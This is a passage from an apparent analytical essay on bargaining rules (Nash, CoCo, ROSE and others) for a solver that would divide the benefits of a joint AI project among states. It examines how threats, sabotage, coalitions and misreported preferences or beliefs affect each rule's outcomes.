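|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) → (15, 0) | 50 → 57.5 | 50 → 50 |
| (20, 60) → (15, 40) | 30 → 37.5 | 40 → 50 |
| (20, 60) → (0, 50) | 30 → 25 | 40 → 50 |

When both states start with 20, the threat gains A nothing, because B would accept 50 with or without it. But if B starts with 60, its floor determines the agreement, and A gains each unit by which the threat lowers that floor, until the floor reaches 50. The threat, which would reduce B's holding by 20 and A's by 5 if carried out, now gains A 10 units, compared with 7.5 under the Nash solution.

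The bottom row shows a further drawback of floors. If A makes a threat that would hurt A twice as much as it hurts B, A loses money under the Nash solution but gains 10 with floors. A's own losses don't matter as long as A would still get less than 50 without a deal. Floors therefore remove a restraint on threats that would badly hurt the party making them, when the rival has a strong fallback.

Floors also change who has a reason to make threats. With no-deal payoffs of 20 for A and 60 for B, B gains nothing by lowering A's payoff, since B gets 60 regardless. Only A, the weaker state, can gain from a threat, and it would target whatever lets B do without the project. B gains one unit for each unit it adds to its own no-deal payoff above 50, twice the Nash rate, so it has a strong reason to build up and defend its independent AI programme.

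Whether real bargainers treat fallbacks as floors depends on how a negotiation can end. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected to the common practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs in the Nash formula. An outside option is what a party gets by leaving to do something else. If B can expect 50 by staying, a threat to leave for 20 is not credible, so A need not concede anything to it. If B could leave for 60, A must offer 60 but has no reason to offer more. The experiment favoured this prediction over the conventional one.

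In Anbarci and Feltovich's Aberdeen experiment, by contrast, agreements changed with the no-deal payoffs even when neither payoff was more than half the total. If the payoffs had acted only as floors, they would have had no effect in those cases. But the partners in this experiment received their no-deal payoffs whenever time ran out, whether or not anyone wanted to leave.

In theory, too, a fallback's effect depends on whether it can be imposed on a party or only chosen. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) describes an earlier model of alternating offers in which an outside event can end the talks at any moment and leave both parties with their fallbacks. Because both parties risk receiving these payoffs, they must be subtracted from what each party gets in a deal, as in Nash's formula. When a party gets its fallback only by choosing to leave, the fallback sets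 the minimum that party will accept.

A stakeholder vote to reject a policy is a deliberate exit, so it fits the floor model. If a crisis between two armed states ends the talks against both governments' wishes, Nash's model fits better. When A has prepared sabotage and either side could trigger a conflict by accident, B has to worry about ending up with zero even though neither state would choose to leave. B might then concede something to A before the solver runs, whatever formula it uses.

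A rule that uses outside options as floors also needs a second set of payoffs. Ray and Vohra distinguish a party's outside option from its disagreement payoff, which it receives while no arrangement is in place. The solver subtracts the disagreement payoff from what each party would get under an agreement and maximises the product of these gains, as Nash proposed. It uses the outside option only to exclude agreements that would give a party less. If the two payoffs are the same, scale invariance requires the solver to subtract that shared value, which gives Nash's original formula.

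The separation matters for threats that are already under way. Suppose A sabotages B during the talks, so that A gets 15 and B gets 0 while they wait for a deal. These payoffs belong in the disagreement point, and the split is (57.5, 42.5) even if the outside options act only as floors. A solver could avoid rewarding the sabotage by using an imaginary disagreement point, such as a world where nobody violates anyone's boundaries, and using the real fallbacks only as floors. With (20, 20) as the imaginary point, A would gain nothing from the sabotage as long as B's real fallback was no more than 50 beforehand.

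### Groups that can leave together

With three or more stakeholders, some may leave as a group. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) extended Nash's theory to this case. Their solution treats what a group could get by leaving as a constraint, excluding any agreement that every member of some group would reject in favour of the group's own plan. Among the remaining agreements, it still maximises the product of the parties' gains over their individual disagreement payoffs.

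They derived this from adapted versions of Nash's assumptions plus a new one they call the expansion axiom. Under this axiom, if the solution selects one of two acceptable outcomes, there must be some way to scale up everyone's payoffs in both outcomes that keeps the selected outcome in the solution without changing the groups' options. This rules out formulas that subtract some average of what each party could get in smaller groups.

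Ray and Vohra give an example that applies easily to a joint project. A, B and C can share 100 units. A and B could make 80 without C, and no other group could make anything. An equal split gives each party 33.3, but A and B would both rather leave and take 40 each. If they must divide their 80 units by the same rule, 40 each is their only credible plan. The full group therefore needs to give only one of them 40 to stop the pair from leaving. The solution is (40, 30, 30) or (30, 40, 30).

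A fair draw between these two outcomes would not work if A and B could leave beforehand, because each would expect 35 from the draw and 40 from the pair's plan. The solver would have to choose one outcome openly, and A and B would disagree about which.

Now suppose C can sabotage the pair's separate project, reducing its value from 80 to 60. A and B could then get only 30 each by leaving, so they would accept the equal split, and C's share would rise from 30 to 33.3. Further damage would not increase C's share. Under the Shapley value, C would start with only 6.7 and gain a third of a unit for each unit of damage until the pair's project was worthless. Treating groups' options as constraints thus limits what C can gain from sabotage, but C still profits when the constraint affects the outcome.

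Vohra and Ray interpret their solution as a pragmatic form of equality when parties can freely transfer utility, because it brings total payoffs, and not just gains over no deal, as close to equal as possible without causing a group to leave.

Sometimes no agreement can meet all the constraints at once. In Vohra and Ray's pollution example, three countries choose how much to spend on cleaning up, and all three benefit equally from each other's efforts. For identical countries, their formulas give these payoffs:

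| Arrangement | A country outside any agreement | Each country in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2.67 | – |
| Two cooperate, one stays out | 3.50 | 2.89 |
| All three cooperate | – | 3.46 |

All three countries do better by cooperating than by acting separately. But a country that leaves expects the other two to keep cooperating, because they would rather have 2.89 each than 2.67. It can therefore benefit from most of their clean-up while spending less itself. To keep everyone in, the full group would have to give each country 3.50, which is more than it can provide.

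A joint AI project could face the same problem if its main benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe for everyone. An ordinary Nash solver that treated "no deal" as every state acting alone would use 2.67 as each state's no-deal payoff and propose 3.46 for each. It would report large gains for all three, although each could do slightly better by letting the other two continue without it.

The remaining countries could prevent this by binding themselves to stop cooperating if anyone left. A country considering leaving would then expect a payoff of 2.67 from leaving, so it would stay. But the commitment is a threat, since carrying it out would lower the payoff of each remaining country by 0.22 and that of the departing country by 0.83. A system that disregarded every threat would also disregard this one, and the three countries would lose their best agreement.

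## The ROSE value, a rule built to ignore destructive threats

A solver that receives only policies and no-deal payoffs has no information about how a state got its no-deal payoff. Another kind of rule starts from what each state can do and specifies which of those abilities should count. The best-known rule of this kind, the CoCo value, rewards threats in full, and the ROSE value is an attempt to fix that.

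### The CoCo value and the price of a button

CoCo is short for "cooperative-competitive". Kalai and Kalai (2011) explain it in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* with an example of two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers a day and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and if they choose the same place they split its customers equally. Without cooperating, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the first had the beach alone and the second took the airport, they would earn $680 in total.

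The CoCo value assumes that the players can sign binding agreements and pay each other, and that each cares only about the expected amount of money. If T is the best joint total, then

A's value = T/2 + C/2 and B's value = T/2 − C/2,

where C is the result of an imaginary contest in which each player maximises its own payoff minus the other's. In the contest both vendors would choose the beach, where the first is $200 ahead. The values are therefore 340 + 100 = $440 and 340 − 100 = $240. The first vendor takes the beach, earns $600 and pays the second $160 to work at the airport.

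Kalai and Kalai point out that when two players can pay each other, Nash's threat game gives the same answer as the CoCo value. A CoCo solver would therefore search each state's options for the most damaging threat and reward the state for having it.

Suppose A and B can produce 100 units together and neither has an advantage in the contest, so each gets 50. B then acquires a button that would destroy 30 units of A's utility without affecting B's. B would press it in the contest, which would put A 30 units behind. A's share therefore falls to 35 and B's rises to 65, even though B never actually presses the button and the joint total is still 100.

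Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, defend counting such threats because they want to measure what a position is worth, including its power to threaten. In one application, an official can approve or block the projects of a large group of people. Each project is worth one unit to its owner and nothing to the official. The official's value is about a quarter of the total, an estimate of the bribes the post could bring in. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42% of the total between them, but if either one's approval is enough, they get only about 8%. Founders could use figures like these when deciding how many stakeholders should have a veto. But if a solver allocated these amounts, every stakeholder would have a reason to look for something to block.

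Counting threats can also leave a player worse off than having no negotiations. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, the first player can either leave both players with 0 or let the second choose an outcome worth 1 to the first player and 5 to the second. Without an agreement, the first player would accept the 1, and the second would get 5. The value is (3, 3), so the second player pays 2 units to avoid an act that would have hurt both. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that the same thing can happen when players cannot pay each other.

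### Which assumption to give up

In a 2022 series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor tried to remove the incentive to make threats. Kalai and Kalai had proved that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions, so any other rule must break at least one. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the third post in the series, rejects the condition that a player never loses by gaining an option.

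The game of Chicken shows why that condition is doubtful. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. Adding a steering wheel gives that driver a new option but removes the advantage, because the opponent can now demand that each driver swerve some of the time.

Diffractor's first repair changed the fallback so that each player does the best it can for itself, given the other's fallback. The players then split the surplus equally. More precisely, the fallback is a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and neither can gain by ignoring it.

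This works well against A's sabotage threat, which would leave B 20 units worse off and A 5 units worse off. A would not choose sabotage for its own sake if the talks failed, so the fallback stays at (20, 20) and the deal at (50, 50).

But a game can have many correlated equilibria, and the rule doesn't choose among them. With three or more parties, it is also unclear what a group could achieve alone, since that depends on whether the others unite or fight. A commenter added that players would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, to move the equilibrium in their favour.

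### When only one state can act

Diffractor then looked for a rule in the simplest case, where B acts and A can only pay B. Suppose B has three actions.

| B's action | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's favourite | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Best joint policy | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Spite | −60 | 20 | −40 |

Under the CoCo value, B's best move in the contest is the spiteful action, which puts B 80 ahead of A, so B gets 90 and A gets 10. Under the ROSE value, A pays B just enough to make the best joint policy as good for B as B's favourite, so B gets 40 (plus a token amount) and A gets 60. The spiteful action has no effect because B would not choose it.

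A more obvious fix would start from B's favourite action and split the surplus equally, which gives (35, 65). But this result can jump. If B's value for spite rose from 20 to 40.01, spite would become B's favourite action, and the split would move to about (0, 100). Under the ROSE value, the same change would reduce what A gets by only 0.01.

Diffractor proved that in this one-sided case the ROSE value is the only rule that meets five conditions:

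- Each player gets at least what it can secure alone.
- The players reach the largest possible total.
- Adding a copy of an existing option changes nothing.
- B, the only player who can act, never loses by gaining an option.
- The rule is threat-resistant.

A rule is threat-resistant if the payoffs stay the same when every player i is given buttons that can destroy up to D(i, j) units of player j's utility. Pressing a button doesn't reduce player i's own utility or prevent any other action. The payoffs must stay the same for any limits D(i, j), even if one player's buttons can do devastating damage and another's can do none.

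With the numbers in the table, the proof goes as follows:

1. Start with a smaller game. B has a "settle" button that gives the states (60, 40), plus any original action worth at least 60 to A, which is only the best joint policy. A is sure of 60, B can secure 40, and no option totals more than 100. The result must be (60, 40).
2. Give B buttons that destroy either state's utility. By threat resistance, the result stays the same.
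3. Restore B's other two actions. B could already produce the same payoffs by settling and then destroying something. For example, settling and destroying 50 of A's units gives (10, 40), the same as B's favourite. The restored actions are therefore copies and change nothing.
4. Remove the settle button and the destructive buttons, which leaves the original game. B cannot gain from losing options, so it gets at most 40. It can secure 40 with its favourite action, so it gets exactly 40, and A gets the other 60.

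### When both states can act

For two active players, the rule imagines a coin toss that decides who goes first. The first player commits to a strategy, and the second is expected to respond with whatever is best for itself. The first pays the second just enough to choose the response with the highest joint total instead. The most that A can extract in this way is

E_A = the maximum, over A's strategies, of (the highest joint total B's response could produce − the highest payoff B could get for itself).

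The second player can then improve on this. It offers to guarantee the first player that amount if both carry out the best joint plan, and it keeps the rest. A therefore gets E_A when it goes first and T − E_B when it goes second. The average is

A's ROSE value = T/2 + (E_A − E_B)/2.

ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". Its formula resembles that of the CoCo value, but the players compete to extract surplus rather than to finish ahead of each other.

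B now gains nothing from its button that destroys 30 of A's units. If B commits to pressing it, the joint total and the most A could get for itself both fall by 30, so the difference between them stays the same. The button doesn't reduce what A can extract either, because when A goes first, pressing it would help neither B nor the joint total. The value stays at (50, 50).

Suppose B would enjoy pressing the button, and that enjoyment is worth 2 units to B. The ROSE value then becomes (48, 52), whether the button would destroy 30 of A's units or 3,000. Because B's gain depends on its own enjoyment, building a more destructive weapon doesn't help B, though claiming to enjoy using it more would.

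Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule for responding to unfair offers is another way to reach the same values. If a fair split of $10 is $5 each and somebody insists on $9, the other side accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. The greedy player then expects less than $5 and would have done better to ask for half. A commenter on a later post, *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, doubts that this prevents threats, because the threatener has the same incentive as the target to commit to a policy first and make the other side adapt.

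### More than two players

Diffractor first extended the two-player rule with the Shapley value, treating each possible coalition and its opponents as two large players.

The result can be too low for a player to accept. Suppose nine housemates share a house with a bomb, which counts as a tenth player. If the bomb explodes, everyone gets 0. If it doesn't, each housemate gets 10 and the bomb gets −1. The bomb can secure 0 by exploding, so the housemates need to give it at least 1.

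Under the Shapley version, any team that includes the bomb has to cover its loss, so the bomb adds −1 to a team unless it joins first or last in the order, when it adds 0. With ten players, its average contribution is −0.8. The housemates therefore give it only 0.2, and it explodes. A small state that would lose slightly from a joint project, and could stop it alone, would be in the same position.

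The final ROSE value puts all the players in one random order instead of dividing them into two teams. Each player would act for itself on its turn, so the players before it have to pay it to cooperate. A player's payoff for a given order is the amount it adds to what the players before it could extract, and its ROSE value is the average over all orders. The bomb can now collect from everyone before it, whichever team they would have been on.

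In every order, each player gets at least what it can secure alone and at most its highest payoff in the original game without side payments. For the bomb, both bounds are 0, so it gets exactly 0, and the housemates pay it 1 unit in total. The destructive buttons still have no effect, however many players there are.

### Testing it on a threatened breakdown

The ROSE value's threat resistance covers actions that cause harm whatever the other side does. A state that threatens sabotage if talks fail is making a conditional threat, and Diffractor acknowledged that such threats can still benefit whoever makes them.

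The effect is easiest to see in a standard bargaining problem. Let M_A and M_B be the two parties' ideal payoffs, as in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A ROSE point is a frontier outcome (a, b) where

λ(M_A − a) = M_B − b,

with λ again the steepness of the frontier at that point. Both parties fall equally short of the most they could ask for, once λ converts A's units into B's. No-deal payoffs enter the formula only through M_A and M_B. If a threat changes neither of these ceilings, the ROSE point doesn't move.

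On the straight frontier, cutting B's no-deal payoff from 20 to 0 raises A's ceiling from 80 to 100. Any further cut has no effect, because no division of the 100 units gives B less than zero.

| Situation | Nash split | ROSE split |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, (20, 20) without a deal | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| A has a costless button that destroys 20 of B's units, deal or no deal | (60, 40) | (50, 50) |
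| Failed talks would leave (15, 0) | (57.5, 42.5) | (57.5, 42.5) |
| Failed talks would leave (15, −40) | (77.5, 22.5) | (57.5, 42.5) |
| Failed talks would leave (−10, −40) | (65, 35) | (50, 50) |

The original threat is worth 7.5 units to A under either rule, so the ROSE rule gives no protection against it. The rule does stop A from gaining more by making a breakdown catastrophic for B. The ROSE split is independent of the no-deal payoffs only when both are at or below zero. Diskin and Felsenthal's reference point offers similar protection.

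The result is worse if the solver also models A's choice to prepare the sabotage. When A goes first, it can set the sabotage to happen automatically if B refuses, which lets A extract all 100 units. When B goes first, A would refuse any offer below 20 but would not use the sabotage, so B can extract 80. The ROSE value is then (60, 40). The 5 units A would lose by carrying out the sabotage no longer reduce its share, although they do under the Nash and CoCo rules. If B can prepare an equally harmful automatic response, each state can extract everything when it goes first, and the split returns to (50, 50).

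The rule looks better on a curved frontier. On a quarter circle of radius 100, a threat that moves the no-deal payoffs from (20, 20) to (15, 0) raises A's share at the central ROSE point from 70.71 to 71.66. Under the Nash solution, the same threat gains A 3.85 units, about four times as much.

### Prices, defences and the baker's profit

Nobody has a simple way to distinguish conditional threats from ordinary conduct. One commenter described a homeowner who can defend their gold against a thief. The defence makes stealing worse for the thief, so it has the form of a conditional threat, but few people would want a bargaining rule to ignore it. The same is true of a state's air defences.

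Another commenter imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. Say the loaf is worth $3 to the customer. Throwing it away gains the baker nothing, so under the ROSE value the customer pays one cent. If they bargain before the baker spends $1 on ingredients, the price is $1.01, which leaves the baker one cent of profit. Similarly, a state that had already built data centres for a joint project could be paid almost nothing for their use.

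The answer changes if the list of possible actions includes posting a price. The baker can then commit to selling the loaf at $3 or throwing it away. Whichever party goes first extracts the full $3, so the ROSE price is $1.50. But "pay or I throw away the loaf" has the same structure as "concede or I sabotage your power grid". A solver that rewards both threats would reward sabotage, but refusing to reward either would leave the baker with nothing. To treat them differently, the solver needs a prior decision about what each party is entitled to do, such as a rule about boundaries.

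### Several answers to one bargain

Unlike the Nash solution, the ROSE rule can select more than one outcome in the same bargaining problem. In Salamanca's taxed sale, the tax leaves the seller with at most $7 while the buyer can gain up to $10, so there are two ROSE points, at prices of $3.50 and $5.

Diffractor suggested bargaining again over which point to choose, with a fallback that gives each party what it would get at its less favourable ROSE point. In the taxed sale, the seller's fallback is $3.50 and the buyer's is $5, and a second round gives a single price of $4.25. In harder cases, each further round should leave less in dispute, although Diffractor had not proved this. Another commenter worried that one stubborn player could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount still in dispute.

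Every ROSE point is at least as good for both parties as the limited random dictator lottery from davidad's reply to Cederborg, in which the winner can choose any outcome the loser would accept.

### What the solver would have to know

The OAA's solver could use the stakeholders' utilities and a disagreement point to find ROSE points on the frontier. On a straight frontier, these are the same as the Nash solution unless a no-deal payoff is below zero. To ignore B's button, the solver would also need input specifying that B has a button and that the button's damage doesn't depend on A's response.

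It would therefore need a model of what each state could do, including in secret, and the payoffs from every combination of actions. Five states with ten possible actions each have 100,000 combinations, and the states could take their turns in 120 different orders. The OAA's world-model might contain some of this information, since it has to predict how states behave. But the baker's price changed from one cent to $1.50 when the modeller added one kind of action, so rival states would have good reason to argue over which actions to include.

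The ROSE value also assumes that the parties can pay each other in something each values at a constant rate. If they can't, the solver has to find an outcome whose local exchange rates, when put into the ROSE formula, give that same outcome. Diffractor had a general theorem that such outcomes exist for many rules, but ROSE fails one of its conditions, so their existence for ROSE remained unproved.

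Later research has made more progress on values that count threats. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2023) extends the CoCo approach to many players whose actions change the situation they will face next. The method requires each player's actions and rewards, and the probability that each combination of actions leads to each new situation. An exact calculation covers every coalition, or 4,095 coalitions for 12 players. In a 12-player test, sampling 3,000 coalitions made the calculation much faster, with fairly small errors.

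For ROSE, Diffractor proposed sampling the random orders, but had no efficient way to calculate the payoffs for even one order. In a comment under the ROSE post, Diffractor reported finding a different rule that provably resists conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work. Diffractor didn't present that rule in later posts on decision theory and robust optimisation.

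## Misreporting preferences, no-deal payoffs and beliefs

Sabotage and export controls change what a rival would really get without a deal, but lying to the solver is much easier. Most of the solver's numbers come from the stakeholders, so a state can misstate what it would get without a deal, how much it values each outcome, or how likely it thinks an event is. A rule is strategy-proof if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and relative utilitarianism are not strategy-proof.

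### Exaggerated no-deal payoffs

When A and B share 100 units and would each get 20 without a deal, honest reports give each of them 50. If A claims it would get 30, its share rises to (100 + 30 − 20)/2 = 55. A party may exaggerate its alternative to get a better offer, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this among the problems that a framework for sharing an AI system must solve.

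If A were certain that B would report 20, it could claim 79 and get 79.5. But B can exaggerate too. If both claim 55, the claims add up to 110, so no split satisfies both and each state gets its real no-deal payoff of 20.

Each state therefore has to weigh a larger share against the risk of no deal. Suppose each knows its own no-deal payoff but thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, each state claims 25 plus two-thirds of its true no-deal payoff. Two states with 20 each then claim 38.3, and because they exaggerate equally, they still agree on (50, 50). Two states with 40 each claim 51.7. Their claims total more than the 100 available, so they lose a deal that would have given each of them 10 more units. Agreement happens only when the true payoffs total 75 or less, so 44% of worthwhile deals fail. Because these are the least valuable deals,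 the states still collect 84% of the possible gains on average.

No procedure can remove this loss completely. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a buyer and a seller with private information will sometimes miss a trade that would benefit both, whatever bargaining procedure they use. Their theorem has several conditions:

- Each side knows only its own value for the object. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
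- The ranges overlap, so nobody knows beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, and either can refuse after learning its own value.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

With the equal odds in the example, they showed that no procedure does better on average than 84%.

The theorem applies to the two states if we treat A as the seller and B as the buyer. A's no-deal payoff is the least A would accept, and 100 minus B's no-deal payoff is the most B would pay. The ranges of these two amounts overlap if the no-deal payoffs might total more than 100. If everybody knows that neither state could get more than 50 without a deal, a fixed equal split always works and nobody has to report anything. That is hard to know when either state might win a race to build powerful AI.

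The states' no-deal payoffs are also probably not independent, because one state's chance of winning the race depends on the other's chance of losing it. When payoffs are linked, a designer can in principle use each state's report to check the other's. The known schemes can require very large side payments, which rival states might not honour.

Treating no-deal payoffs as floors changes which lies benefit a party. Claiming a no-deal payoff of 30 then gains A nothing, since A would get 50 anyway, but claiming 70 gets A 70.

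Asking only yes-or-no questions does not prevent exaggeration either. In the three-option example from Choo and colleagues, stakeholder 3 needs at least 0.3 and gets 0.32 from the lottery. If it rejected everything below 0.38, all three could still agree on a lottery, and stakeholder 3 would gain. If it held out for 0.39, the algorithm would report that no agreement was possible.

### Seeming less averse to risk

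A state can also tell the truth about its fallback and lie about its preferences. Suppose neither state gets anything without a deal, and let x be A's share of the total. A reports a utility of x^a, while B reports that its utility is simply its own share, 1 − x. The Nash solution maximises x^a(1 − x), which gives

x = a/(1 + a).

A gets half the total when a = 1 but only a third when a = ½. In the second case A is averse to risk, and would be just as happy with a certain quarter of the total as with a coin toss for all of it. Most of its satisfaction comes from the first few units, so giving it more adds little to the product of gains.

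If the solver could choose only fixed splits, A could get two-thirds by claiming that a is 2. But a party with those preferences prefers to gamble, so a solver that can use lotteries would offer a fair coin toss, with the winner taking everything. That would bring A's expected share back to one half, so A can do no better than report that every unit is worth the same.

Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this kind of reporting in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Under the Nash solution, each party's best strategy is to appear as tolerant of risk as its known ranking of the certain outcomes allows, whatever the others do. This result applies when everybody knows each party's ranking but not its attitude to risk, as Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*. When the parties divide a single good, each claims to value every unit equally,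 and they get equal shares. The lie is fairly harmless here, since it gives a risk-averse state half of the good instead of a third.

Under other rules, a party benefits from different lies. The table shows how many of 100 units A gets if B honestly reports that it values every unit equally.

| What A reports | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth the same | 50 | 50 | 50, if the midpoint breaks the tie |
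| Utility is the square root of its share | 33.3 | 38.2 | 25 |
| 50 units would meet all its needs | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |
| The last unit is worth slightly less than each of the first 99 | 50 | Just under 50 | 99 |

An honest risk-averse party does best under Kalai–Smorodinsky and worst under relative utilitarianism. The bottom row is more worrying because a tiny lie can give A almost everything under relative utilitarianism. When both parties value every unit equally, all splits tie under that rule, and even a tiny lie breaks the tie.

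B can defend itself by claiming that 50 units would meet all its needs. A then gets no more than 50, whatever it reports. If both states make this claim, neither can gain by changing its report, and they split the total equally. But B has to lie to get its half, whereas under the Nash solution an honest B gets at least 50 whatever A reports.

### Copying a rival's priorities

Most agreements cover more than one issue, which gives a state more to lie about. Suppose states A and B divide computing time and satellite data. A values all the computing time at 60 and all the data at 40, while B values them at 40 and 60. With no-deal payoffs of zero and honest reports, the Nash solution gives A all the computing time and B all the data.

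| Reports | A's real payoff | B's real payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 60 | 60 |
| A claims 41 for computing and 59 for data; B is honest | 66.1 | 50.8 |
| Both copy each other's priorities in this way | 40 | 40 |

A gains by reporting preferences close to B's. It still gets all the computing time, because B values that even less than A claims to, but the solver now treats this as a poor result for A and also gives it 15% of the data. If both states misreport this way, each receives the item it values less.

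Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that bargaining can still lead to a sensible result when the parties lie strategically about their preferences. One such result is an allocation in which both parties receive the same amount of play money and buy what they like best at prices that clear the market. Sobel proved that any such allocation, calculated from the parties' true preferences, is an equilibrium of the game in which they choose what preferences to report, for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

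In the example, the two items can have equal prices. A then spends its whole budget on computing and B spends its on data, so each gets 60. In the false reports that match these prices, the parties claim to value the two items equally. The solver is then indifferent among many divisions, and Sobel's game lets the parties propose how to break the tie.

But other prices clear the market too, because neither party can buy more of an item than exists. The resulting payoffs range from (66.7, 50) to (50, 66.7). Two states that lie strategically could therefore reach an efficient outcome, but they would still have to agree on which one. If they guess wrong about each other's reports, they could get 40 each.

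In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel showed that the same allocations are equilibria under relative utilitarianism, and gave conditions under which they are the only equilibria without randomised reports. Kıbrıs extended the result for bargaining rules to every efficient and individually rational rule, as long as the parties report that each extra unit of an item is always worth the same. Changing the formula therefore does not remove these equilibria, but it changes how much an honest party loses to a dishonest one.

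A shared AI policy is more like a public good, which everybody uses at once, than a pile of goods to divide. Kıbrıs also studied bargaining over how much of a public good to produce and who pays for it. Suppose states A and B each have a budget of 50 and can spend some of it on a shared safety system. At any price per unit, A would spend 60% of its budget on the system and B would spend 20%. The equilibrium sets a different price for each state so that both want the same amount. They build 40 units, and A pays 30 and B pays 10.

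This result requires every party to prefer having some of both goods to lacking either one. Without that condition, Kıbrıs found equilibria that waste resources, even with only two parties. A state that saw no value in the safety system, or valued nothing else, would not meet the condition.

### When the parties disagree about the world

Davidad's version-control system records where stakeholders agree to disagree about the facts. If the solver uses each state's own world-model to evaluate a policy for that state, the best compromise may be a bet between states on the facts they disagree about.

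Critch illustrates this with a robot that must divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each owner gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

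Critch proved that any Pareto-optimal policy has to work in this way. At each step, the machine maximises

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[U_B].

Here w_A and w_B are the weights from the original agreement, and o is everything the machine has observed. P_A(o) is the probability of those observations under A's model, given the machine's actions, and E_A[U_A] is the utility A's model now predicts for A. When the cake looks red, Alice's goals count nine times as much as Bob's, relative to the original weights. The effect builds up over time. If A's model gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance, B's gives each 40%, and all ten happen, the weight on A's goals relative to B's grows by a factor of about 58.

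A bet like this can look good to both sides and still be a bad deal. If the cake is in fact equally likely to look red or green, Alice and Bob will each average 15, less than they would get by cutting it in half. A report to stakeholders that used each state's own model would show large gains for both, much of which would come from their differing beliefs.

*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) points out that such a contract succeeds only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after its bets have been settled. A state whose forecasts had failed for several years would have little remaining influence over the system and a strong reason to try to shut it down.

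A state can also gain by pretending to hold beliefs close to the other state's. Suppose two states can divide control of a shared system, and full control is worth 100 to each. State A thinks a new chip design has a 60% chance of working, and state B thinks 40%. With honest reports and no-deal payoffs of zero, the Nash solution gives A control if the design works and B control if it fails, so each expects 60. If A instead reports a 41% chance, it also gets 15% of the control if the design fails. By its real forecast, A now expects 66.1, while B expects 50.8. These numbers match the computing and data example because a share of control in each possible future acts as a separate good.

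A stakeholder can therefore gain by reporting a false model that closely resembles that of its rival, B. Reviewers looking for implausible claims would probably miss it, since B already believes something very similar.

Secret knowledge makes the problem worse. If A has already tested the design and knows that it works, A can still report 60%, and B will expect 60 from the bargain but get nothing. A could also rig the bet by helping the design to succeed. Critch excludes secret knowledge by assuming that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, and he calls this assumption critical. He suggests that future designs of the machine could let a party trade information for influence over it.

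Beliefs also affect the no-deal payoff. A state can publish a model in which it would easily win an AI race, then use the model's forecast to claim a higher no-deal payoff. Critch mentions that a party could also misstate its beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions will affect it. Under the Nash solution, this can help the party only if it exaggerates some effects more than others.

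The OAA's practice of planning for the worst case might discourage betting. If both states accept that the design's chance of working could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, each would expect only 40 from the bet in its worst case, while sharing control equally would guarantee each of them 50. This protection against betting disappears if the solver keeps a separate, more confident model for each state.

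A rule can be strategy-proof, meaning that no party gains by misreporting its beliefs or preferences, but such rules are very restrictive. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, describe an earlier theorem by Bahel and Sprumont about plans that specify an outcome for each possible future. The theorem covers rules that always choose a plan if it is everyone's favourite. If there are at least three possible outcomes, every such rule that is strategy-proof assigns each possible future to one party, whose favourite outcome is chosen if that future occurs.

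Some of these rules allow honest betting. Suppose that, by default, A gets control if a chip design fails and B gets control if it works. The rule swaps these outcomes only if A reports that success is more likely than failure and B reports the opposite. If they honestly report a 60% and a 40% chance of success, the swap happens and each expects a 60% chance of control. If A instead claims 41%, there is no swap, and A expects only a 40% chance.

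But these rules can never choose a compromise outcome. They could not choose a policy worth 70 to each state, because it would be nobody's favourite. Panda and Pramanik also considered rules under which honesty is obviously best, meaning that the worst result of being honest is at least as good as the best result of lying. Only dictatorships meet this standard. Leaders who do not trust a mathematical argument about their incentives may therefore be hard to reassure.

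### Withholding benefits to make honesty pay

A less drastic approach keeps the Nash solution but makes parties pay for their influence. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, designed a strategy-proof procedure for dividing goods without using money. For parties with equal weight, it has three steps:

1. Calculate the Nash solution from everyone's reports.
2. For each party, calculate what the others would get from the Nash solution if that party were absent.
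3. Give each party a fraction of its Nash bundle and discard the rest. The fraction is the product of the others' utilities in step 1, divided by the product of their utilities in step 2.

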